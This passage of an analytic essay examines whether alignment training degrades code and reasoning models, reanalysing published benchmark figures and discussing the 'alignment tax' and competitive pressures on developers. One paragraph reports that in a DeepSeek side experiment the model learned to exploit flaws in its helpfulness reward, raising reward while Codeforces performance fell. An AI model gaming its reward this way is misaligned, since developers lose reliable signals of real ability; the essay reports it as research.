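| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 109 | 102 | 109 | 105 |
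| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 118 | 121 | 120 | 114 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the clearest loss. It solved 100 of 164 problems (0.610) before SFT and 95 (0.579) after it, then 92 (0.561) with DPO or 89 (0.543) with BoNBoN.

Sivapiran and Uddin report that across the functional tests, which cover correctness and efficiency, 47.4% of results for instruction-tuned models got worse, 36.8% did not change and 15.8% improved. They also report that only 25% of the models that declined during SFT recovered fully.

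These results support the argument that developers should consider capability loss before they choose a pathway and pay for the training. Developers have good reason to start from an instruction-tuned model, because it usually ends up ahead. With DPO, the base version of Llama-3-8B improved from 61 HumanEval problems solved to 87, but the instruction-tuned version still solved more after the same training. However, losses are common when training starts from an instruction-tuned model. They often appear after SFT, when the developer could still stop, and the second stage seldom undoes them.

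The argument is stronger when the comparison includes Meta's released model with no further training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 100 problems as released, more than any version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained. A developer who compares only the two pathways will miss the option of using the released model as it is.

The gains from the training were also modest. On CODAL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO, but none of the other four instruction-tuned models gained more than 0.03 points on average. These scores are for models trained for code quality, while the correctness scores are presumably for models trained on the correctness pairs. If so, the models whose HumanEval scores fell got worse at what their training was meant to improve, rather than losing correctness in exchange for more readable code.

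### How far the published figures hold up

In their summary, Sivapiran and Uddin give the improvement rate for instruction-tuned models on functional tasks as 51%, more than three times the 15.8% in their detailed results. They do not define the cases behind either figure. The percentages in the detailed results match 9, 7 and 3 results out of 19, but the paper never mentions a set of 19.

The published scores allow 50 comparisons of instruction-tuned models before and after alignment, across five models, two methods and five scores (HumanEval and MBPP in both versions, plus EvalPerf).

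| Count | Fell | Unchanged | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published shares | 47.4% | 36.8% | 15.8% |
| All 50 comparisons | 25 (50%) | 9 (18%) | 16 (32%) |
| Treating changes under one point as unchanged | 19 (38%) | 23 (46%) | 8 (16%) |
| The 40 comparisons of correctness, without EvalPerf | 23 (57.5%) | 9 (22.5%) | 8 (20%) |

Declines outnumber improvements in every row, so the pessimistic figures fit the data better than the 51% does. Even if a developer could pick the better of the two methods for each score, only 10 of the 25 scores would rise.

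EvoEval shows the same pattern, though one row of its results looks wrong. In the more precise table in Sivapiran's thesis, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B have identical scores after BoNBoN in five of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error. Without that row, scores for instruction-tuned models fell in 37 of the 63 comparisons, rose in 21 and did not change in 5.

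The losses are mostly small, however. Across the 40 comparisons of correctness, scores fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 3.7 points on average and the other four models about half a point. Without Llama, there are 15 declines and 16 improvements across all five scores, and 15 declines and 8 improvements for correctness alone. The 50 comparisons also amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because both methods start from the same SFT model and HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems.

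The most alarming figures are the weakest evidence. Sivapiran and Uddin describe a 40% fall in CodeLlama-7B's functional performance as a catastrophic failure. The figure is for the base model, which solved five of HumanEval's 164 problems before DPO and three after (scores of 0.030 and 0.018), so it had almost no ability to lose.

They also report a catastrophic failure rate of 20% (one model in five) for instruction-tuned models and 0% for base models, though the 0% is hard to reconcile with the base model's 40% fall. The one failure appears to be CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, whose code quality score fell from 0.60 to 0.37 with BoNBoN. But the judge gives each answer at least 1 point, so an average below 1 should be impossible. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports 6.00 or 5.46 for the same model, depending on the reference answers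 the judge saw. The lower scores might include zeros for answers that the judge could not rate, but the paper that reports them does not mention any. Without an explanation, those scores are poor evidence of a collapse.

Two smaller errors in the paper's text are reason to be cautious about its other figures. The paper gives the same average improvement, 42.3%, for base and instruction-tuned models while arguing that base models improve much more. It also says that CodeLlama-7B-Instruct fell from 0.427 to 0.402 on EvoEval's wordier problems, but the table shows a fall from 0.335 to 0.323.

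### Whether an eight-problem drop could be chance

Sivapiran and Uddin publish one score for each model and method, without repeated training runs or significance tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's net loss of eight problems with DPO could therefore be partly luck. Because both versions of the model attempted the same 164 problems, the right test is a paired one, which uses only the problems that one version solved and the other did not. The exact form of McNemar's test gives

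$$p=2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{b+c}$$

where $b$ is the number of problems that only the original model solved, $c$ is the smaller number that only the aligned model solved, and $p$ is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if neither version is better.

If the aligned model lost eight problems and gained none, $p$ is 0.008, which is strong evidence of a real decline. If it lost 14 and gained six, the net loss is the same but $p$ is 0.12, and the decline could reasonably be due to chance. The published totals do not show which of these happened.

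The loss in this model is probably real rather than chance, given its other scores. Its MBPP score also fell, from 244 problems out of 378 to 238 with DPO and 232 with BoNBoN, and all ten of its comparisons in the main count are declines. Many of the changes in the other models amount to two or three problems, and a second training run might well reverse their direction.

### Whether an early decline predicts a lasting one

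Sivapiran and Uddin recommend that developers consider stopping if a model gets worse during SFT, so the claim about early warning matters most for practice. The 25% recovery rate matches one model in four on HumanEval. Across both pathways, four of the ten models declined during SFT, and only DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct returned to its starting score. It fell from 109 problems to 102, then regained all seven with DPO. Of the six models that did not decline during SFT, only CodeLlama-7B-Instruct ended below its starting score with both methods.

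A pattern this strong would arise about 12% of the time if early declines and final failures were unrelated. The pattern is stronger across a larger set of tests. Of the instruction-tuned models' 25 scores, 13 fell during SFT, and four of these returned to their starting level with at least one of the two methods. Of the 12 that did not fall, 11 ended at or above their starting level with at least one method. Some connection is expected because the second stage starts from the model SFT produced, and scores from the same model tend to move together.

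The warning does not apply to every kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) damaged the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, by inserting errors such as a wrong operation or a missing step into worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained the model on 361 variants of this data, then applied reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This method samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

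As the share of corrupted solutions in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data rose to 100%, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption, and its correlation with accuracy after SFT was close to zero. SFT on eight nonsensical three-line sums led to a final accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on correct solutions and 35% with no SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer and that reinforcement learning finds the reasoning.

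A developer who had stopped at the first decline would have discarded models that were about to recover. But the reward in these experiments directly measured the ability that SFT had damaged. Preference training for readable code or polite answers has no such reward to restore a lost skill, so early declines may matter more there.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high SFT scores do not reliably predict what later reinforcement learning will achieve. Weyssow and colleagues saw something similar when they trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct for code quality and tested whether its code still worked. Its HumanEval score rose from 37.9% to 51.2% after SFT on answers from GPT-4, then fell to 43.1% after DPO. A check run only after SFT would have missed the later loss of more than half the gain.

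That result can count as a gain or a loss, depending on which earlier model is the baseline. The finished model writes working code more often than the original did, which Weyssow and colleagues present as evidence that alignment improves correctness. But it does 8 points worse than the model before DPO. They suggest that DPO helped less because it rewarded the preferred qualities rather than working code.

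### How much depends on the recipe

Other teams aligned similar models without losing ability. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Miao, Gao and colleagues also started from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, with the same initial HumanEval score of 0.390 (64 problems). DPO raised their model's score to 0.427 (70 problems), whereas Sivapiran and Uddin's version fell to 61 problems. Miao and colleagues' other two models also improved on both HumanEval and MBPP. *CodeDPO* (2024) also reports gains from DPO after SFT, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reaching 83.5% on HumanEval.

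The two studies used different training recipes. Miao and colleagues applied DPO directly to the instruction-tuned model, without another round of SFT. They used about 3,000 preference pairs, compared with about 70,000 for this model in the later study. When they trained only on the preferred answers, the number of HumanEval problems CodeLlama-7B-Instruct solved fell from 64 to 59.

The researchers also made sure that each model learned from its own answers. To test whether this matters, they swapped two models' training data. DeepSeek-Coder fell below its starting level on three of four scores when trained on the other model's answers, although it had improved on all four when trained on its own.

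The same problem may have affected Sivapiran and Uddin's results. They say they generated separate pairs for each model because models learn better from their own answers, but they list only five data sets of each type for ten models. The instruction-tuned models may therefore have learned from answers written by the weaker base versions. That would help explain why the instruction-tuned models declined, and would mean the decline was partly avoidable.

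A loss that depends on the training recipe is not inherent to starting from an instruction-tuned model, which weakens the case that practitioners give the risk too little weight. The dependence on the recipe also supports that case, because a developer cannot tell from the choice of model and method alone whether alignment will help, and has to compare the result with the original model.

Independent evidence from outside coding supports a narrower version of the case, in which the danger lies in more SFT on a model that has already been through careful instruction tuning. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained four instruction-tuned models on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy fell in all four:

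| Instruction-tuned model | Before | After SFT on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.8% | 12.2% |

After one pass through the data, three of the models lost about half their accuracy in the subject they were being trained on. Medical training had a milder effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained half a point on the test that matched its training data but lost 5 and 11 points on two other medical tests.

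Ruan and colleagues were proposing a different training method, so they had little reason to tune this baseline well. They also sampled the mathematics answers with high randomness, which they say amplifies the damage. The baseline used SFT without preference data, so it matches only the first stage of the code experiments. Still, a developer who adds a quick round of SFT to a finished model could easily make the same mistake.

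All of these models are small, and the ones in the code experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Sivapiran and Uddin acknowledge that models with more than 70 billion weights may respond differently. The results are most relevant to teams with modest budgets that adapt small open models, and for them the case holds in a limited form. Such a team should keep the original instruction-tuned model as a candidate and test it against the aligned one, because in these experiments the original often wrote working code at least as well. Losses averaging about one point do not settle whether the risk should outrank compute or the demands of the task.

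## The case that the ranking is reasonable

Practitioners may have good reasons to give capability loss less weight than the task or the available compute. A team that tests models against its requirements will already reject any model that has lost a skill the team needs. Large models also seem to lose little capability in alignment training, and some kinds of training raise scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All three arguments are weaker for teams that adapt small open models.

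### Degradation as a failed requirement

A lost ability does no harm to a team that never needed it. A team that has listed the abilities it needs and tests for them has already dealt with degradation, so it has no reason to tick it as a separate factor. Compute comes earlier in the decision because it determines which options are available. Sivapiran and Uddin themselves kept to models with at most 8 billion weights, partly because larger ones need far more computing.

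In an invented example, a company wants a programming assistant that writes working code for at least 75% of its test problems and secure code for at least 80%. It can use up to 500 GPU-hours for training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

| Option | GPU-hours | Working code | Secure code | Good summaries in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the instruction-tuned model | 0 | 80% | 60% | 90% |
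| Align it with recipe A | 200 | 77% | 85% | 68% |
| Align it with recipe B | 200 | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| Align a much larger model | 2,500 | 88% | 92% | 90% |

The budget rules out the larger model, and the original model's code is not secure enough. The model trained with recipe B produces too little working code, so the company picks recipe A. It has rejected recipe B because of a ten-point loss, without considering degradation as a separate factor.

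In general, a required score puts a ceiling on the acceptable loss:

$$s_{\mathrm{after}}\ge r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_{\mathrm{before}}-s_{\mathrm{after}}\le s_{\mathrm{before}}-r$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{before}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{after}}$ are the model's scores before and after alignment, and $r$ is the required score. The original model writes working code for 80% of the problems and the company needs 75%, so it can accept a loss of up to five points. Recipe A lowers the score by three. An extra penalty would count those three points against recipe A even though the company has already decided it can accept that loss.

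The argument fails when nobody listed the lost skill. The company did not think to require German summaries, because the original model already wrote them well. Recipe A lowered the German summary score by 22 points and recipe B by only three, so the company chose the option that did the most damage. Its German staff will discover this after the release. If the company had required 85% on German summaries, no option would have passed, and it could have looked for a better recipe. Teams can easily leave existing skills off a list of what new training should achieve, and a general-purpose model has far more skills than any team will list.

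Sivapiran and Uddin's results may include a real case. DPO raised CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's score on EvoEval's difficult problems from 10% to 14%, and on its creative problems from 17% to 21%. The same training lowered the score on tersely worded problems from 36% to 31%, and on problems about tool use from 41% to 36%. A team that required only progress on hard problems would have approved the model. EvoEval averages about 120 problems per category, so any one of these changes could be due to chance.

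Sivapiran and Uddin recommend testing on diverse benchmarks and monitoring several kinds of performance during training to detect trade-offs between abilities. This advice implies that task requirements don't catch every loss that matters. They also recommend minimum thresholds, but only for the starting model, because base models that solved fewer than about 10% of the coding problems had too little ability for alignment to improve.

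A team could close the gap by requiring that the aligned model perform no worse than the original on a broad set of tests. This requirement is itself a check for degradation, and how well it works depends on how broad the tests are.

### Early evidence that larger models lose less

Two studies at Anthropic first suggested that the cost of alignment shrinks as models grow. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a very light form of alignment on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. They placed 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, in front of each request. They also trained models to behave as if this prompt were present, a method they call context distillation, by minimising

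$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big]$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the trained model predicts text without the prompt exactly as the original does with it.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and measured the effect on seven general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. They also applied the same RLHF, whose training data contained almost no code, to models that had received extra training on Python, and tested them on HumanEval.

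| Study | Change to the model | Test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | prompt | HumanEval and QuixBugs (writing short programs) | fell | rose |
| Askell and colleagues | prompt or context distillation | Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | fell slightly | fell slightly |
| Bai and colleagues | RLHF | seven general tests, no examples in the prompt | fell | rose |
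| Bai and colleagues | RLHF | seven general tests, with examples | fell | unchanged |
| Bai and colleagues | RLHF on code models | HumanEval | fell | rose |

The larger models in the general tests are those with 13 and 52 billion weights. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment compromises the ability of large models was "an almost-categorical no". They also warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That warning would apply to the code models that lost ability in Sivapiran and Uddin's experiments.

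InstructGPT is the best counterexample. Its largest version had 175 billion weights, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, yet it still lost almost 18 points on SQuAD after RLHF, so size alone doesn't prevent losses. The difference may be partly due to the tests. Most of Bai and colleagues' general tests are multiple choice, while InstructGPT lost the most on tests that required it to write out an answer. TriviaQA, the one general test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, also requires a model to supply the answer itself.

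The gains in coding were modest. When Bai and colleagues gave the code model from before RLHF a prompt with a couple of worked examples, it did slightly better than the model after RLHF. RLHF had probably made an existing ability easier to use. Askell and colleagues' coding results are less relevant to capability loss from training, because a prompt does not change weights and so cannot cause forgetting. They suspect that the long prompt confused the small models, and caution that stronger forms of alignment might reduce capabilities more.

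The losses in small models may also come partly from the data. Bai and colleagues collected human feedback on answers from models with 52 billion weights, then used it to train models of every size. Miao and colleagues later found that code models learn better from their own answers, so the small models in the Anthropic study may have been at a disadvantage unrelated to their size.

### What two developers measured in 2025

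Developers can measure capability loss more directly by testing the same model after each stage of its training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Its developers first trained the model to reason through mathematics and programming problems. They then used SFT to teach it to answer with or without visible reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and human preferences. The scores below are for answers with reasoning.

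| Test | After reasoning training | After SFT on both modes | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (a model judges answers to hard requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
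| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The model became much better at following instructions and using tools, and slightly worse at the hardest mathematics and programming. Its AIME score fell by 2.4 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. Yang and colleagues ran each problem 64 times, which keeps chance variation small, so the drop is probably real. They suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they write that they chose to accept this in exchange for versatility.

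This is clear evidence that a developer measured the capability loss and treated it as the lesser consideration. The decision looks sensible for a general assistant, because the model gained 12 points on instruction following and 22 on tool use and lost less than three points on competition problems. The earlier version would have been better for a customer who wanted the model only for competition mathematics.

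DeepSeek published similar figures for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that combined rewards for correct reasoning with rewards for helpful and safe answers. DeepSeek also trained another model, R1-Zero, from the same base model with rewards only for correct answers and a fixed format.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Finished R1 |
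|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges which answer is better) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 66.4 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

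Scores rose on 17 of 20 benchmarks in the final stage. The largest fall was about three points on Chinese factual questions. Whether the model had forgotten facts or had started to decline more questions can't be determined from the published scores. The other two falls, both on tests of general knowledge, were 0.2 points each.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the preference and safety rewards, because the model kept training on reasoning problems in the same stage, and gains from that could hide a loss. The comparison with R1-Zero gives some reason to suspect a loss. R1 is far more pleasant to use and better at programming, but it scores nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad and four points lower on graduate-level science. But the two models' training differed in many ways, so the preference rewards may not be the cause.

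In one side experiment, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. In another, Guo and colleagues rewarded a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning in one language instead of mixing several. Its performance held steady in mathematics and got slightly worse in coding. They kept this reward in R1's training because people find the result easier to read.

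DeepSeek also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked more of this exploitation. The finished model's small losses are therefore partly due to such precautions. They are good evidence that developers can keep capability loss small by watching for it, but much weaker evidence that they can ignore it.

### Whether small teams can expect the same

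Both companies had resources that most of the practitioners in Sivapiran and Uddin's survey probably lack. Training R1 took about 41,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $82,000, excluding the base model, R1-Zero and the preparation of training data. The companies could also keep rewarding the model for mathematics and programming while they trained it for preferences. A team that downloads a finished model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it cannot simply continue the original training alongside its own.

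Alibaba skipped the full procedure for its small models and trained most of them by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's outputs. For an 8-billion-weight model, distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning needed and produced a higher score on AIME 2024 (74.4, compared with 67.6). Stage-by-stage figures like those for Qwen3-32B therefore don't exist for the small models that a modest team would be likely to adapt.

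Within the range of sizes that such teams use, a larger model does not reliably lose less capability. The largest instruction-tuned model in Sivapiran and Uddin's experiments lost more than the smallest. Anthropic's models began to gain capability at 13 billion weights, but that size is a poor guide to current models. Askell and colleagues pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens, while Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3. A model of a given size can now start alignment training with far more ability than it could in 2022, and neither Anthropic study shows how that affects the loss.

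Data from public collections can also damage a small team's model, because many of these collections include answers that decline a request. *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model fine-tuned with such answers did 4 to 33% worse on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding than one fine-tuned without them. Both models were fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show how much ability either lost from its starting point. It does suggest that a team's model could lose ability through data the team had not chosen for safety training.

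Miao and colleagues' gains show that alignment training on a small budget does not always reduce capability. But a small team cannot use a large developer's benchmark scores to predict how its own model will fare, because those scores come from a different model and training recipe.

### Training that improves recall

The last argument is that training after pretraining often improves the abilities it might damage. Factual recall is a good test, because researchers have often reported that models lose some of it when they learn to reason or to please users. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found instead that models trained to reason got better at recalling facts.

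One study compared eight pairs of released models, each with an ordinary instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. The questions covered facts about little-known people and things, patent codes and medical codes. One question asks what code 57.95 means in a classification of medical procedures. An instruction-tuned model often immediately guesses wrong, while a reasoning model works down from the chapter to the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then to the correct answer, replacement of a urinary catheter.

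Zhang and colleagues asked each question three times and took the majority answer. They then repeated the test with a structured prompt in which they told the model to work through the classification step by step. The table gives the medical results for five of the eight pairs.

| Pair | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning | Gap in points | Gap with the structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
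| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 48.2% | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2% | 64.1% | 9.9 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9% | 90.5% | 20.6 | 3.6 |

The reasoning version did better in all eight pairs when asked directly. The structured prompt removed most of the gap, so the instruction-tuned models must have already had much of the knowledge but lacked a good way of searching for it.

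Only one comparison includes a base model. On the same medical questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.1%, below the instruction-tuned version's 37.9% and the reasoning version's 48.2%. But 22.1% is about what guessing among four options would give, and the structured prompt alone raised the base model's score to 40.4%. The low score reflects the base model's difficulty with direct questions more than how much medicine it had learned.

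Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts that it could not recall, then tested it on common facts of a different kind, which it also could not recall but which had presumably appeared in its pretraining data. Accuracy on the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with only 0.96% after SFT on the same rare facts.

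To find out why, they varied the training method. A single round of SFT on the model's own correct answers reached 2.4%. Generating new answers from the current model throughout training and keeping the correct ones reached 9.6%, almost as much as full reinforcement learning. The benefit came mainly from having the model repeatedly try to find answers during training.

This experiment was not designed to detect losses. It tested only facts that the model had failed to recall, so the score started at zero and could not fall, and any facts the model could no longer recall went uncounted. Another test, which asked for the nearest category that two patent codes share, shows some sign of a loss. When each code was one step from the answer, DeepSeek-V3 traced the path better than R1, scoring 0.865 to R1's 0.725 on a scale from 0 to 1. R1 did better on longer paths, though there were only 20 questions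 at each length.

The larger problem is that this training rewarded correct answers, whereas alignment training rewards answers that people prefer. The results undermine the idea that any further training erodes knowledge, but they are not evidence that a model keeps its recall when it is trained to be polite or to refuse dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question, despite their age.

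A small team can't easily get the benefit from a stronger model either. The cheapest way to make a reasoning model is SFT on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained this way on R1's answers scored 37.5% on the medical questions, no better than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of its wrong answers and found that in 80% of them the model used words such as "wait" as if correcting itself, but never really changed its first answer.

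## The case that fear of capability loss is the larger danger

Some researchers worry less about capability loss itself than about how developers respond to it. If alignment training makes a system weaker, more expensive or later to market, a developer with competitors has a reason to do less of it. Practitioners who gave capability loss more weight could do harm, since the simplest way to avoid it is to skip the training. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and it applies mainly to kinds of alignment that customers don't value.

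### Where the term comes from

The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with the idea of an alignment tax, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing it. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky as further reading and cites a 2020 talk by Christiano in a footnote. The article's title, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, refers to delay rather than lost ability (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

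According to the EA Forum, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three around the end of 2022 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

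- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. If so, the same work on a model that cost a tenth as much to develop would add 50 to 200% to its development cost. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect that speed to last, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

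Three options in Sivapiran and Uddin's questionnaire correspond roughly to these taxes: compute resources to part of the development tax, time constraints to the time-to-deployment tax, and degradation risk to the performance tax. More than half of respondents ticked each of the first two, while the share for degradation risk is unpublished. The compute and time that alignment requires clearly influence these practitioners' choices, whatever they think about lost ability.

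### Pricing a loss in compute

A company can't easily put a price on a three-point loss on a benchmark. Leike therefore proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing that the aligned model needs, when it answers requests, to regain the old score. As a formula, this is

$$T=\Big(\frac{K_{\mathrm{aligned}}}{K_{\mathrm{original}}}-1\Big)\times 100\%$$

where $K_{\mathrm{original}}$ is the average compute per task with which the original model reaches its score, and $K_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is what the aligned model needs to reach the same score. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

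If a tenth of tasks need four answers and the rest need one, the average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times4=1.3$ answers per task, a tax of 30%. Leike gives 40% for this case because he counts all four answers instead of only the three extra ones.

Suppose the original model writes a working program for 80% of tasks, and automatic tests identify which programs work. If the aligned model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows how many attempts the aligned model needs to reach at least 80%.

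| Success per attempt after alignment | Attempts needed | Tax if the model always makes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 200% |
| 30% | 5 | 400% |
| 1% | 161 | 16,000% |

A developer could reduce this tax by requesting a second program only when the first fails its tests. If the first program passes 60% of the time, 40% of tasks need a second, so the tax falls from 100% to 40%.

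The calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success, but real tasks vary. Two aligned models can both score 60% and benefit differently from extra attempts. If one has a 60% chance on every task, a second attempt raises its score to 84%. If the other always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the remaining four, its score stays at 60% even after a thousand attempts. More compute cannot recover this second kind of loss, which can occur when a model no longer has access to a fact or refuses a legitimate request every time.

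Even where sampling helps, a person or program has to pick the better answer. Tests can do this for code, but legal advice or an essay needs a judge, which takes more computing and makes mistakes. The measure also covers only the performance tax, so it leaves out the cost of developing the aligned model and any delay to its release.

### How competition could discourage alignment

Leike's argument about competition assumes that several companies have about equally capable pretrained models. If one company aligns its model more thoroughly and the model gets worse at some task, customers who need that task may switch to a less aligned competitor. The company then loses market share, and other companies have less reason to use the same methods. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers.

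A company without competitors would also have reasons to avoid the alignment tax. Customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs deter investment, and with each day of delay the company loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version.

Timing may strengthen these incentives. As *pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out, before a release developers think more about a faster competitor, and about the chance that precautions will prove unnecessary, than about a possible accident. Companies often don't regret skipping the precautions until something has gone wrong.

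Leike's real-world example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made some legitimate uses harder, and more people adopted the competitors. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways, such as Stable Diffusion being free to download. A better test would be to offer customers the same model at the same price with two levels of safeguards and see which they choose.

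The buyers in Yaron's survey do seem sensitive to performance and price, since accuracy and cost were among their most common considerations. But alignment also provides much of what buyers want, such as better instruction following and tool use, and market competition encourages that kind of alignment. Alibaba accepted slightly worse results in competition mathematics because general training made Qwen3 much better at both.

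Competition is more likely to discourage alignment that mainly protects people other than the customer. When an agent stops at an access restriction on someone else's computer, the computer's owner benefits, but the customer who wanted the job done quickly is left with an unfinished job and may gain nothing. Leike's exception for markets with enforced alignment standards fits this case, because customers cannot switch to a less careful competitor if every supplier must meet the standard.

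The argument also depends on what a developer uses the model for. Leike expects performance taxes to matter much less for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't compete for customers. Suppose this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which a developer could still afford. Leike adds that the tax must not grow much from one generation of models to the next, or the costs will compound.

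### Whether the tax can be negative

If alignment makes a model more capable, developers have no reason to avoid it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, argues that this has already happened with RLHF. All the major AI companies, including some that seem to care little about safety, use RLHF because it makes their models more useful. GPT-4, for example, is better aligned and far more useful than its base model. The essay also cites Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF improved large models.

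Leike had made a similar point about InstructGPT, which most of OpenAI's customers preferred to base models of about the same size. He thought they would probably still have preferred it if OpenAI had spent much more compute on the base models' answers.

On the usual definition, however, a tax of zero is the best possible result. The glossary entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, calls this case "No Tax". A reader who commented on the essay defended zero as the minimum. RLHF can reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a developer could tell the people who judge the answers to reward only helpfulness. The reader doubted that this would make the model less capable. It might even help, because users often complain about refusals.

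The two sides compare the aligned model with different alternatives. Suppose a base model scores 50 on some test of usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 70, and a version trained to be helpful and harmless scores 68. The alignment tax is then 2 points relative to the helpful-only version, but −18 points (a gain) relative to the base model.

The reader's minimum follows from a definition that compares the aligned model with the best available alternative:

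$$\text{tax}=\max_{u\in U}C(u)-C(a)$$

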